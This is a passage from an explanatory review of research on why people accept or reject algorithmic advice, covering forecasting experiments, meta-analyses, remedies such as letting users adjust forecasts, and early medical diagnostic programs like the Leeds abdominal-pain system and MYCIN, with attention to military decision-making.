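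In other laboratories, seeing an algorithm err often reduced people's reliance on it but didn't always reverse a preference for the machine. Logg and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people relied more on human judgement after seeing an algorithm err. They also cite work by Dijkstra in the 1990s, in which people agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than from a person, even after seeing the system make errors.

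### Error intolerance, and what people expected

Dietvorst and colleagues explain their results by saying that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. The confidence ratings support this. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model in Study 1 was about 3.1 among people who hadn't seen it perform and 2.6 among those who had. Study 4 was the only study in which confidence in the human was significantly lower among people who had seen the human perform.

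Some loss of confidence was reasonable. People in the control group of Study 3b expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed only six correctly. They expected to get 17 right themselves, and participants got about two. People who had seen both sets of results expected about 16 from the model and 9 from themselves. Both estimates were about half the control group's, and by this measure people still expected the model to do better.

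Many people bet on themselves even when they thought the model was more accurate. In Study 3b, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a rank exactly right, 63% chose it if they had not seen it perform, and 55% if they had. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. False beliefs about accuracy therefore can't fully explain these choices. People seem to want an algorithm to be clearly better before they choose it over a human, and to want a bigger advantage after seeing it make errors.

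People may avoid algorithms partly because they expect human forecasters to improve. Participants rated the human forecaster as better than the model at learning from mistakes and at getting better with practice. Participants in Study 2 had little reason to expect improvement, since their own forecasts missed by an average of 29.1 percentiles in the 15 practice rounds and 28.6 in the ten that followed. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from their mistakes.

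The assumption that algorithms don't learn from their mistakes is correct for those that nobody updates. An officer who sees targeting software repeat last month's mistake is right to ask whether anyone is retraining it. But people who don't improve with practice also repeat their mistakes.

### When people give algorithms more weight

Logg and colleagues studied people who had no information about past performance. Most of their experiments compared how much weight people gave the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and when they thought it came from other people.

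| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from "an algorithm" | Weight on advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight from a photograph (1A) | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecasting songs' chart positions (1B) | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting whom a stranger would find attractive (1C) | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Guessing weight again, with a university sample (2) | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

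The result of the attraction task is the most surprising, because attraction seems to be the kind of judgement people would least want to leave to a machine. The researchers asked 119 academics, recruited mainly through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision-making, to predict this result. On average the academics expected participants to give the human advice more weight, by 0.14, and the senior academics were as wrong as the graduate students.

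In Experiment 2, a separate group of 52 people could choose their adviser, and 39 of them (75%) chose the algorithm over another participant. That was probably sensible, since one stranger's guess about a photograph isn't very reliable. In Experiments 1A to 1C, participants were told the human advice came from a group of people, so the quality of the source less easily explains a preference for the algorithm.

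People can give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the researchers described the human advice as one person's estimate and the algorithm's advice as based on the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The best weight is 0.5 for one equally good adviser, but for an average of 314 such people with independent errors it is 314/315, or almost 1. Participants therefore fell short by 0.26 with the person and by about 0.66 with the algorithm. A commander could likewise trust software more than any member of the staff and still trust it far too little.

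### How the two sets of results fit together

The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. The main finding of the 2015 paper concerns how people react after they see an algorithm err, and Logg's participants never saw the algorithm's record. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had not yet seen any results either preferred the model or were about evenly split. Later writers nonetheless often cited the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

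People are also less willing to use an algorithm when it would replace their own judgement rather than someone else's. In Experiment 3, Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from Study 3a, with no information about past performance. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant's estimate, 88% bet on the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and their own estimate. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, at 3.80 and 3.72 out of five. But the first group rated the other participant's estimates at 2.53, while the second rated their own at 2.86. So the second group's greater reluctance came mostly from a higher opinion of themselves rather than distrust of the algorithm.

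In Dietvorst's Study 4, seeing the model err also turned people away from it when the alternative was somebody else's forecasts, so self-regard can't be the whole explanation. But participants in that study were more willing to choose the model than those in Study 1, who were comparing it with their own forecasts. The researchers suggest that aversion may be strongest among people whose own forecasts the algorithm would replace, though they caution against comparing separate experiments.

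The human advice in Logg's experiments also came from ordinary participants. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, 2020) cites research in which people gave more weight to forecasts from human experts than to those from algorithms. That preference is hard to judge without knowing how good the expert is, but it means that "algorithm appreciation" measured against a stranger's guess is weak evidence of how people would choose between software and an experienced intelligence chief.

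### Knowing more and using the rule less

Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, studied people who had reason to think themselves good at the task, whereas the participants in the experiments above had no particular reason to. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes the experiment. Participants took a quiz on the rules of baseball and were then asked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw each player's batting statistics and his team's position in the standings. The researchers also told them that always picking the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time.

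People who did badly on the baseball quiz relied more on the rule and picked more winners than people who did well, but those who did well were more confident. Knowing about baseball seems to have helped people find reasons to depart from the rule, but not to judge when they should. The same research found that people used the rule less when they were given more motivation to do well. If that holds more widely, high stakes could make the problem worse, because people who are trying hard may trust their own effort.

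These participants were fans, however, and the researchers did not assign their level of baseball knowledge, so those who knew a lot may also differ in other ways, such as how much they enjoy working out the answer for themselves.

Sieck and Arkes therefore tested overconfidence more directly. In their first experiment, 114 undergraduates predicted whether potential jurors approved of assisted suicide, using five facts such as age and how often the person attended religious services. Half the students could click a button to see an equation's prediction, and they knew the equation had been right for 77% of the cases used to build it. It was right for 74% of the new cases. Students with the button used it for only 30% to 43% of the cases, depending on the group. They were right 65% of the time, compared with 61% or 62% for those without it. They would have been right 70% of the time if they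 had relied only on the juror's opinion of sex before marriage.

The students then estimated how often they had been right when they disagreed with the equation. Those who had received no feedback guessed 61%, and those who had learned the correct answers during the first part of the task guessed 49%. The real figure was about 25% in both groups. By disagreeing, the students therefore lost about three correct answers for every one they gained. Seeing the answers to 120 cases had not led them to disagree less often.

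This still doesn't prove that overconfidence caused the neglect, because people might dislike equations for other reasons and use confidence as an excuse. In this experiment, students with a better opinion of statistics looked at the equation more often (a correlation of 0.54). But in a third experiment, stronger feedback on the students' calibration reduced their overconfidence, and they then relied on the equation more. That is better evidence that overconfidence is one of the causes, at least among students.

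### The belief that a case is unique

Another proposed cause is the belief that an algorithm can't take proper account of an individual. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' MBA studies rated people as better than the model at treating each student individually. In the airline task, which was about US states, participants saw no such advantage for people, and in the larger study they gave the advantage to the model. Presumably few people worry that a formula will overlook what is distinctive about a state.

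*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) generalises this idea. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and that the decision doesn't need to be personalised, and otherwise prefer a human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a human doctor even when an AI system is more accurate, because they feel the decision requires an understanding of their circumstances. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to a psychological need "to be recognized as a unique individual".

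The person a decision is about has that need. A commander choosing where to send a brigade has no need for the software to recognise their individuality, and the nearest equivalent is a belief that this battle is unlike the ones in the data. Unlike a wish for recognition, that belief can be true or false, and it is sometimes a good reason to distrust a forecast.

### Two reviews from 2025

The evidence for the capability and personalisation account is a meta-analysis of 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants. It measures preferences with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is positive here when people favoured AI. On average, people favoured AI when it seemed more capable and personalisation seemed unnecessary (d = 0.27), and favoured humans in all other cases (d = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means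 that a randomly chosen response to the human would be more favourable than one to the AI about 64% of the time.

The second figure combines different reasons for preferring a human. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* separates them, though it divides the studies slightly differently. Aversion was strongest (d = −0.70) where AI seemed less capable and nobody needed a personalised decision. Refusing help from a tool that seems worse is prudent, and is a mistake only if that belief is wrong. When AI seemed capable but the decision seemed personal, d was −0.36. This is closer to aversion in the strict sense, because people were turning down something they had reason to think was better.

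The account predicts averages better than individual studies. Even under the conditions that favour AI, four out of five new studies should fall between −0.26 and 0.66, according to the supplement's 80% prediction interval. The studies also differed in many ways besides capability and personalisation, so the pattern can't establish that these two beliefs cause the preference. In the account's favour, when the researchers replaced the two beliefs with ratings of how analytical or emotional a task was, none of the alternatives predicted when people would prefer AI.

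Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) reviewed consumers' responses to AI in *Not all AI is created equal*. Across 440 results and 76,142 participants, the average d was −0.21, a small preference for humans. The average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards, according to their full results in *Descriptive Statistics*. The latest study in the review came out in 2023, so even the later average mostly reflects reactions to AI that was much weaker than today's.

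Aversion declined unevenly. Since 2020, people's judgements of how competent or accurate AI is have shown no aversion (0.02), but their behaviour still has (−0.19). A survey in which officers call a system competent would therefore not show that they will use it.

Participants were averse to AI when the human alternative was an expert (d = −0.27) but showed almost no preference when it was not (d = 0.01). This fits the suggestion that Logg's participants favoured the algorithm partly because the people it was compared with were not experts. Aversion was also stronger towards AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than limited autonomy (−0.05), and stronger in law and public safety (−0.45) than in business operations and management (−0.12).

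Researchers have rarely tested when people reject a better algorithm. Only 35 of the 440 results come from studies that presented the AI as superior to the human, and 275 come from studies that didn't specify its performance. The average was −0.11 for superior AI, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and −0.53 for inferior AI. Consumers seem to respond to quality, and much of what researchers have called aversion may be a reasonable response to AI that was worse or of unknown quality.

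Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their individual comparisons support this only modestly. Aversion was somewhat weaker when participants had money at stake and when researchers measured behaviour, but neither difference was statistically significant, and the few results from field settings showed slightly more aversion. The two reviews also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded far more negatively to robots than to any other kind of AI, though this rests on only 13 results. The other meta-analysis found that where people preferred AI, physical robots strengthened that preference. Conclusions about particular kinds of AI evidently still depend on which studies a review includes.

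### From students and online workers to experts

Experiments with students and online workers are useful for isolating causes. Researchers can change a single word in the description of an adviser, or randomly choose who sees an algorithm's errors, and then compare hundreds of people. An army could not easily run such a test on its generals. If seeing errors makes people with no professional stake in the outcome rely less on an algorithm, then professional pride isn't necessary for the effect.

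The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often experts would reject an algorithm, or how much worse their decisions would be as a result. Dietvorst's participants had no skill at forecasting MBA results, so almost any departure from the model was a mistake. An experienced officer may have skill and information the model lacks, which would make some overrides worthwhile. The participants also made one all-or-nothing choice, with at most $10 at stake. An officer can usually accept one recommendation and reject the next, and may have to answer for the result.

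The gap between people who are new to a task and people who have done it for 20 years seems more serious than the gap between online volunteers and other participants. In the consumer review, aversion was −0.26 in online samples and −0.16 in others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The baseball study suggests that experience makes people less willing to use a rule, and studies of professionals offer some support for this. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1996 study by Whitecotton in which financial analysts who were more confident in their own forecasting relied less on a decision aid. In a later experiment, Logg and colleagues found that US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms.

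Surveys also suggest that working forecasters underuse algorithms. Dietvorst cites one of 149 professionals in industries including banking and manufacturing, many of whom did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. In another survey, of 240 firms, many did not use algorithms for forecasting, and the firms that did made smaller or fewer errors. But better-run firms may both adopt algorithms and forecast well for other reasons. A survey also can't show whether a manager who ignored a forecast had seen the algorithm fail, had never received the forecast, or knew something it left out.

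## Experiments on what makes people accept algorithmic advice

To find out why people underuse a good algorithm, researchers can change how they offer it and see whether people use it more. They have tried giving people some control over the forecasts, more practice, explanations, and advice only some of the time. In most of these experiments the algorithm was better than the participants, so using it more almost automatically made them more accurate.

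### Letting people change the forecast

In the 2015 experiments, people had to commit to either the model's forecasts or their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey suspected that many refused the model because they could not correct forecasts that seemed wrong. In experiments published in 2018, the researchers let some participants alter the model's forecasts.

In the first experiment, run in a university laboratory, participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict their percentile scores on a mathematics test. They knew that the model used the same facts and missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some had to accept all of its forecasts or none. Others could accept them and then move each one by up to 10 percentiles, or replace up to 10 of the 20 with their own. The second experiment used the airline task, and the third repeated the test-score task online with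 three different caps on adjustments. The table shows the share of people who chose the model.

| Experiment | Participants | No changes allowed | Small changes to every forecast | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores, laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 percentiles) | 73% |
| Airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks) | 77% |
| Test scores, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 percentiles), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) | not tested |

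Whether people could change the forecasts by up to 2, 5 or 10 percentiles made no detectable difference. On average, they moved them by only 1.3, 2.6 and 5.0 percentiles, respectively. Being allowed to change the forecasts seems to have mattered more to them than making large changes.

A cap also limits how much accuracy people can lose. If nobody can move a forecast by more than d, then

error after adjustment ≤ model's error + d

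so a cap of 2 can add at most two percentiles to the average error. The actual cost seems to have been smaller. In a fourth experiment, 818 people picked a method for their second round of forecasts. Those who adjusted the model by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9 on average, compared with 18.2 for those who left it alone and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People who adjusted it without any limit missed by 20.3. Participants had chosen their own methods, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

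By a rough calculation from these figures, a group's average error is about 21.5 percentiles if 47% use the unaltered model and the rest rely on themselves, and about 19.8 if 71% use the model with small adjustments. The adjustments would have to add roughly two percentiles of error to cancel the benefit of the extra users.

That benefit exists only when people are free to refuse the model. In the first round of the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and people who had to use the unaltered model made significantly smaller errors than people who could adjust it freely. But they were less satisfied, and their satisfaction fell further when they learned how far off the forecasts had been. When everyone could choose again, only 12% of those who had been made to use the unaltered model chose it, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it. An organisation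 that orders people to follow a model will therefore gain accuracy at first, but they may abandon the model once the order lapses.

The main result has held up in a different task. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with help from a model whose average error was about 80 bicycles. When people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 51.1% chose the model. When they could change each forecast by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% did. The average error was 128 bicycles in the first group and 110 in the second. A third group, whose members saw every forecast and could use it as they liked, had an average error of 100, which was still worse than the model alone.

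A small cap on adjustments suits a number, such as an estimate of when a convoy will arrive, but an officer can only accept or reject a recommendation to strike a building. The closest equivalent in these experiments is letting people replace some forecasts outright, which attracted as many users as capped adjustments but had a less reliable effect on accuracy. In the airline experiment, people with that option did no better than people who had to accept or reject the whole set of forecasts.

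A cap on the size of adjustments would also block the large changes that may be needed in a broken-leg case, which is the best reason for an override. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to an algorithm's forecasts reduced error, while their small ones brought no benefit. They suggest that people with important outside information might do better if they could make changes of any size to a limited number of forecasts.

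Most decision-support systems already let users change anything. Officers who ignore such a system have more control than the participants whose changes were capped, so offering them control is unlikely to make them accept its advice.

### Practice and feedback

Feedback shows people the algorithm's mistakes and their own, so its effect depends on what they believed beforehand. People who expected a nearly perfect algorithm will be disappointed, while people who overrated themselves may become more willing to accept its advice.

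Whether people accept algorithmic advice also depends on how much feedback they get. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2021), participants predicted whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds and received feedback after each one. They could use a forecasting computer that was right 70% of the time, and their own intuitive forecasts were usually significantly worse. They used the computer more as they gained experience.

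A shorter trial might have misled many of them. Someone who guesses at random, independently of the computer's errors, has a 24% chance of doing at least as well as the computer over 10 rounds and about a 4% chance over 40. The participants in the 2015 MBA study saw only 15 forecasts, from a model with a much smaller lead. An officer who tries a new system on ten cases during an exercise could likewise form a false impression of it.

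Even long practice doesn't always make people more willing to accept algorithmic advice. The students in Sieck and Arkes's experiments needed feedback on their own overconfidence, so knowing the outcomes may not be enough unless someone also counts how often overrides were right.

Experience with a task can also make people rely less on an algorithm. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, had people forecast share prices after seeing an algorithm's forecast, which they could use as they wished. Inexperienced participants relied about as much on a poor algorithm as on a good one. Experienced participants relied on the algorithm less than inexperienced ones did, which is an improvement only if the algorithm is poor.

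Another approach is to persuade people that the algorithm improves. Reich and colleagues proposed showing consumers that algorithms can learn from their mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested a simpler method, labeling the algorithm as "learning". In five studies with money at stake, 1,167 people did financial or healthcare tasks, and they used algorithms with the label more than those without it. A truthful label does not reduce accuracy. But the label would presumably increase use just as much for a model that nobody has retrained for years, and even a model that does improve may be worse than the person using it.

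### Explaining how the algorithm works

Explaining a recommendation might make people more willing to follow it, because they may find it hard to reconcile an opaque one with their own reasoning. Several studies support this, including one from 2019, cited by Bohlen and colleagues, in which Yeomans and colleagues found less aversion when people understood how a model reached its recommendations.

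Their own experiment tested the idea with a model that was simple enough to show in full. It predicted bicycle rentals by adding up separate effects:

predicted rentals = baseline + effect of temperature + effect of time of day + …

with six factors in all. Half the participants saw a graph of each factor's effect before they began. Of those who then had to decide whether to use the model, 63.9% of the people who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who had seen the graphs also made slightly smaller errors (109 bicycles against 116), but this wasn't statistically significant either. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect on accuracy this small.

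The graphs described the model in general, and participants saw them before they knew they would have to choose. Explaining each forecast as it arrived might have had more effect, but it might also have done harm. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at noticing and correcting a model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in, according to a summary by the Inclusive Design Research Centre.

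*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with employees who decide how many of each product to send to a fashion company's shops. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand.

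Employees accepted more recommendations from the opaque model when they felt very uncertain about demand. They also did better with it, even though the two models performed similarly. Brown reports that overruling the simple model led to more empty shelves and lower revenue.

DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company, ten of them decision makers, to find out why. When the simple model recommended something unexpected, employees looked at how it worked, made up a story about what it had missed, and overruled it. The researchers call this "overconfident troubleshooting". The knowledgeable fans in the baseball study seem to have done much the same. Employees had fewer grounds for overruling the opaque model because they couldn't see how it worked.

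The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model. The researchers think this reassured them, and attribute the result to the combination of opacity and peer involvement. The experiment can't separate the two effects, so it doesn't show that opacity alone makes people trust an algorithm. Other evidence suggests that peers matter in their own right. In an experiment with several rounds, Freisinger, Unfried and Schneider found that people were more likely to adopt an algorithm if they knew that others had used it successfully.

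Colleagues' involvement is a reasonable basis for trusting a model if they checked its accuracy and could have stopped its release, but a much weaker one if they only attended a couple of meetings and approved the screen layout.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

Designers can also have a system withhold advice that is likely to be poor. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, but in only 12 of the 20 where its confidence is lowest. If it gives no advice on those 20, it will be right in 68 of the remaining 80, or 85%. The user gets more accurate advice but has to decide the 20 hardest cases alone.

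Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when an AI withholds advice in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*. Their 455 online participants made eight personal finance decisions, each time giving an answer, seeing the AI's response and then answering again. For one group, the AI advised every time. The other group knew that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would be useful, and on two of the middle four decisions it displayed "No advice available". The researchers compared how often each group switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

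The silences were in fact random, and all the advice participants received was sound. Better advice therefore can't explain any difference between the groups.

Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, 53% of responses followed the advice if the AI had sometimes stayed silent, compared with 38% if it had always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%, a small difference that could be due to chance. People's ratings of their own skill predicted who responded well to the silences, but their actual accuracy at the task did not.

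The AI's occasional silence seems to have helped by preventing a decline in acceptance. When confident participants' first answers were wrong, those whose AI always gave advice followed it 57% of the time early on, but only 41% later. Those whose AI sometimes stayed silent went from 61% to 67%. The researchers think that people who trust their own judgement get tired of weighing up one recommendation after another. Confident participants reported less mental effort when the AI was sometimes silent, but the researchers estimate that this explains only about 2 of the roughly 15 percentage points of difference in acceptance.

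On the two decisions where the other AI gave no advice, the constant adviser recommended a second good option even to people who had already picked a good one. That could be irritating, but the researchers found no sign that people who encountered more disagreement became less receptive.

In an exploratory analysis, the silences also improved confident participants' final accuracy relative to everyone else's. If this result holds up, it is encouraging for people who advise senior officers, because those officers are likely to rate their own skill highly. But a 15-minute experiment can't show whether the benefit would last over months of use. A junior analyst who depends on the system might also find its silences unhelpful.

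### Which remedies work on average

*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 89 results from 32 experiments that tested ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen person who received one of these remedies would be more favourable to the algorithm than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56% of the time.

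The researchers divided the remedies into those that changed the person, the algorithm or the context in which people used it. Changing the context worked best, with an average effect of 0.55, or about 65% on the same measure. They thought the most promising remedies included telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

Multiplying the logarithm of each experiment's odds ratio by 0.55 converts its percentages to this scale and allows a rough comparison. Permission to make small changes had an effect of about 1.05 in the 2018 laboratory experiment, between 0.5 and 0.7 in the two online ones, and 0.55 in the bicycle study. The graphs in the bicycle study had an effect of 0.09, and occasional silence had an effect of 0.34 for confident participants and −0.14 for the others. Giving people some control is therefore the best supported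 of these remedies, and a general explanation of the model is among the weakest.

The average combines very different remedies, and the experiments also varied in their tasks and participants, so it is a poor guide to the effect of any one remedy. Neither of the two context remedies includes information about the algorithm's accuracy, so both could make a bad algorithm more popular.

### More use or better judgement

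A remedy that makes people accept more advice of every kind will help or harm depending on how good the advice is. Suppose an officer and a piece of software disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the software is right on 70 of them. An officer who accepts 40% of its recommendations, without being able to tell good ones from bad, ends up right on 46 questions. If a remedy raises acceptance to 60%, the officer will be right on 54. Now suppose that the enemy has changed its vehicles and the software is right on only 40 of the 100. The same remedy will reduce the officer's correct answers from 52 to 48. In general,

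change in accuracy = rise in acceptance × (share of disagreements where the advice is right − share where it is wrong)

An officer who can tell right recommendations from wrong ones does better than either. With the original software, an officer who accepts 60% of the right recommendations but only 20% of the wrong ones will answer 66 questions correctly. That officer accepts 48 recommendations, while the officer who got 54 right accepted 60. A study that counted only acceptances would rank the less accurate officer higher.

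Few of these experiments measured whether people could tell good advice from bad, and the results of those that did are not encouraging. Tse and colleagues' inexperienced participants didn't distinguish a good algorithm from a poor one, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants became worse at catching large mistakes. In the bicycle study, 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had access to its forecasts. Some may have known when to depart from it, but over 20 forecasts others would have beaten it by luck.

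People can also value an algorithm more than its record justifies. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy share-price forecasts from an algorithm, financial experts or their peers. Participants offered the most for the algorithm's forecasts and overpaid for them, although these forecasts were no better than the others.

Some people may follow an algorithm because they would rather not look closely. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which 2,512 people acted as loan officers. An AI system rated one applicant in each pair as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could ask for an explanation, which might have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. Many declined it, and participants were most likely to do so when their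 bonus depended on the borrower repaying the loan. Those who declined showed no aversion to the algorithm that needed correcting, and a clearer explanation would not have helped them because they never opened it.

Wolczynski's participants never received bad advice, so nobody knows whether the confident ones who stayed receptive would also have accepted more bad advice. An army could find out by running a similar trial with its own officers, mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong with good ones, and counting how often the officers accept each kind.

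## Physicians and diagnostic aids from the 1970s to now

Doctors have had diagnostic programs for more than fifty years, long enough to show things a short experiment can't, such as whether people keep using an aid after the researchers leave. Tim de Dombal's team at the University of Leeds built one of the first, for acute abdominal pain. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A doctor filled in a structured form about the patient, and staff entered the answers into a 4.7-tonne computer, which took up to 20 minutes to return a probability for each possible diagnosis.

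The program used a simple version of Bayes' rule:

score for a disease = share of past patients who had it × share of those patients with finding 1 × share with finding 2 × …

Statisticians call this method naive because it treats the findings as unrelated among patients with the same disease. In Leeds, about 28% of patients had appendicitis and 49% had "non-specific" pain that needed no surgery. Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second. Multiplying each group's share of patients by its symptom frequency gives scores of 0.168 for appendicitis and 0.098 for non-specific pain. If the patient also has a second symptom with the same frequencies, the method rates appendicitis about five times as likely as non-specific pain.

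During 1971 the team tested the program on 304 patients, using the facts that a registrar (a mid-ranking surgeon) had recorded on first seeing each one. Its top diagnosis was right for 91.8% of patients. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 79.6%, despite often arriving hours later, when the signs were clearer. Doctors had collected all the program's information, so its advantage came from combining that information better, as Meehl would have predicted. The surgeons didn't see its diagnoses at the time, so they had no chance to accept or reject them.

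That chance came when eight British hospitals installed the program on small computers. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. Where the trial encouraged doctors to get an immediate computer diagnosis, they ran the program themselves for 44.5% of patients, and a research assistant ran it for another 29.6%. Someone other than the doctor therefore ran the program for about 40% of the patients who got a computer diagnosis.

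Few of the doctors seem to have objected to the program itself. Of 76 users who answered a survey, 30% found it time-consuming when they were busy, but only four disapproved of it on principle, and 94% thought it should be more widely available. The survey probably overstates doctors' approval, because it covered users, and the few doctors hostile to the program had ignored it.

The first doctor to see each patient made the right diagnosis 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. This before-and-after comparison can't show what caused the changes, but in four of the hospitals Adams and colleagues also divided 112 doctors into groups that received different parts of the package. The structured form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding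 the computer raised it to 64.8%. Doctors who completed the form but ignored the computer would therefore still have had more than half of the improvement.

### When the better algorithm stopped being better

The Leeds program's advantage over doctors did not last. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton (1989) tested it at three Scottish hospitals and concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

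| Setting | Cases | Program correct | Doctors correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior doctor) |
| Eight British hospitals (Adams and colleagues) | 5,739 with a program diagnosis | 68.2% | 65.3% (first doctor, all patients in the test period) |
| Three Scottish hospitals (Sutton) | 6,962 | 48% to 59% | 65% |

The three rows show that a doctor in Scotland who ignored the program in 1989 because its reputation came from Leeds would have been right. An amended version that Sutton also tested reached only 56% to 62%. The rows don't show a steady decline, because the patients and the seniority of the doctors differ between them.

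Wong and colleagues describe a Scottish centre where the program was at first more accurate than every clinician, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 55% over 15 years, ending below the average for resident doctors. They attribute this to data drift, meaning that the patients or their records changed while the program's table of past cases didn't. They also report an unpublished observation by one of the original Leeds researchers that doctors gradually stopped entering the obvious cases. If so, the program's measured accuracy could have fallen each year just because the cases it received were getting harder. Any organisation that lets people choose when to consult an algorithm will have the same difficulty interpreting its accuracy record.

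### A program that never reached the wards

MYCIN, a Stanford University program from the 1970s, matched experts at recommending antibiotics but went unused. It applied about 450 if-then rules that its developers had gathered from specialists.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested MYCIN on ten difficult cases of meningitis. They compared its prescriptions with the treatment each patient had received and with the prescriptions of eight people at Stanford: five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident (a doctor in training) and a medical student. Eight outside experts then rated every prescription without knowing who had written it or that one prescriber was a computer.

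The experts rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist got 62.5%, or 50 acceptable ratings out of 80 to MYCIN's 52. This is good evidence that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists on these ten cases, but weak evidence that it did better.

MYCIN's developers intended to test it on hospital wards but never did, and they stopped work on its medical knowledge in 1978. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons. Doctors would have had to type in answers, including test results already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on machines that hospitals didn't have. Funders wanted either a finished medical product or research on AI, and few would pay for both. The developers' medical collaborators were also leaving the project.

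MYCIN therefore provides little evidence about whether doctors reject good advice, because it never gave practising doctors any. Its developers still suspected that doctors would have resisted it. They thought that doctors at a teaching hospital might not want help with antibiotics even if they needed it, and that professional pride and legal responsibility would make doctors demand an explanation for each recommendation. They also admitted that they had been naive to expect high performance and a proven need to be enough for adoption.

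Their next program, ONCOCIN, used forms that cancer doctors already filled in. In one version, doctors entered their own treatment plan, and the program interrupted only if it rated the plan significantly worse than its own. The developers reported that doctors would use an aid in a carefully chosen setting like this one.

### Chest pain and the forms in the dispenser

In the 1980s, emergency doctors began to receive a simpler aid for deciding whether to send patients with chest pain to a coronary care unit. This formula, called the acute ischemic heart disease predictive instrument, combined four facts from the patient's history with three from the electrocardiogram to give the probability, between 4% and 90%, that the heart muscle was short of blood. In a trial at several hospitals, it reduced unnecessary admissions by 30%.

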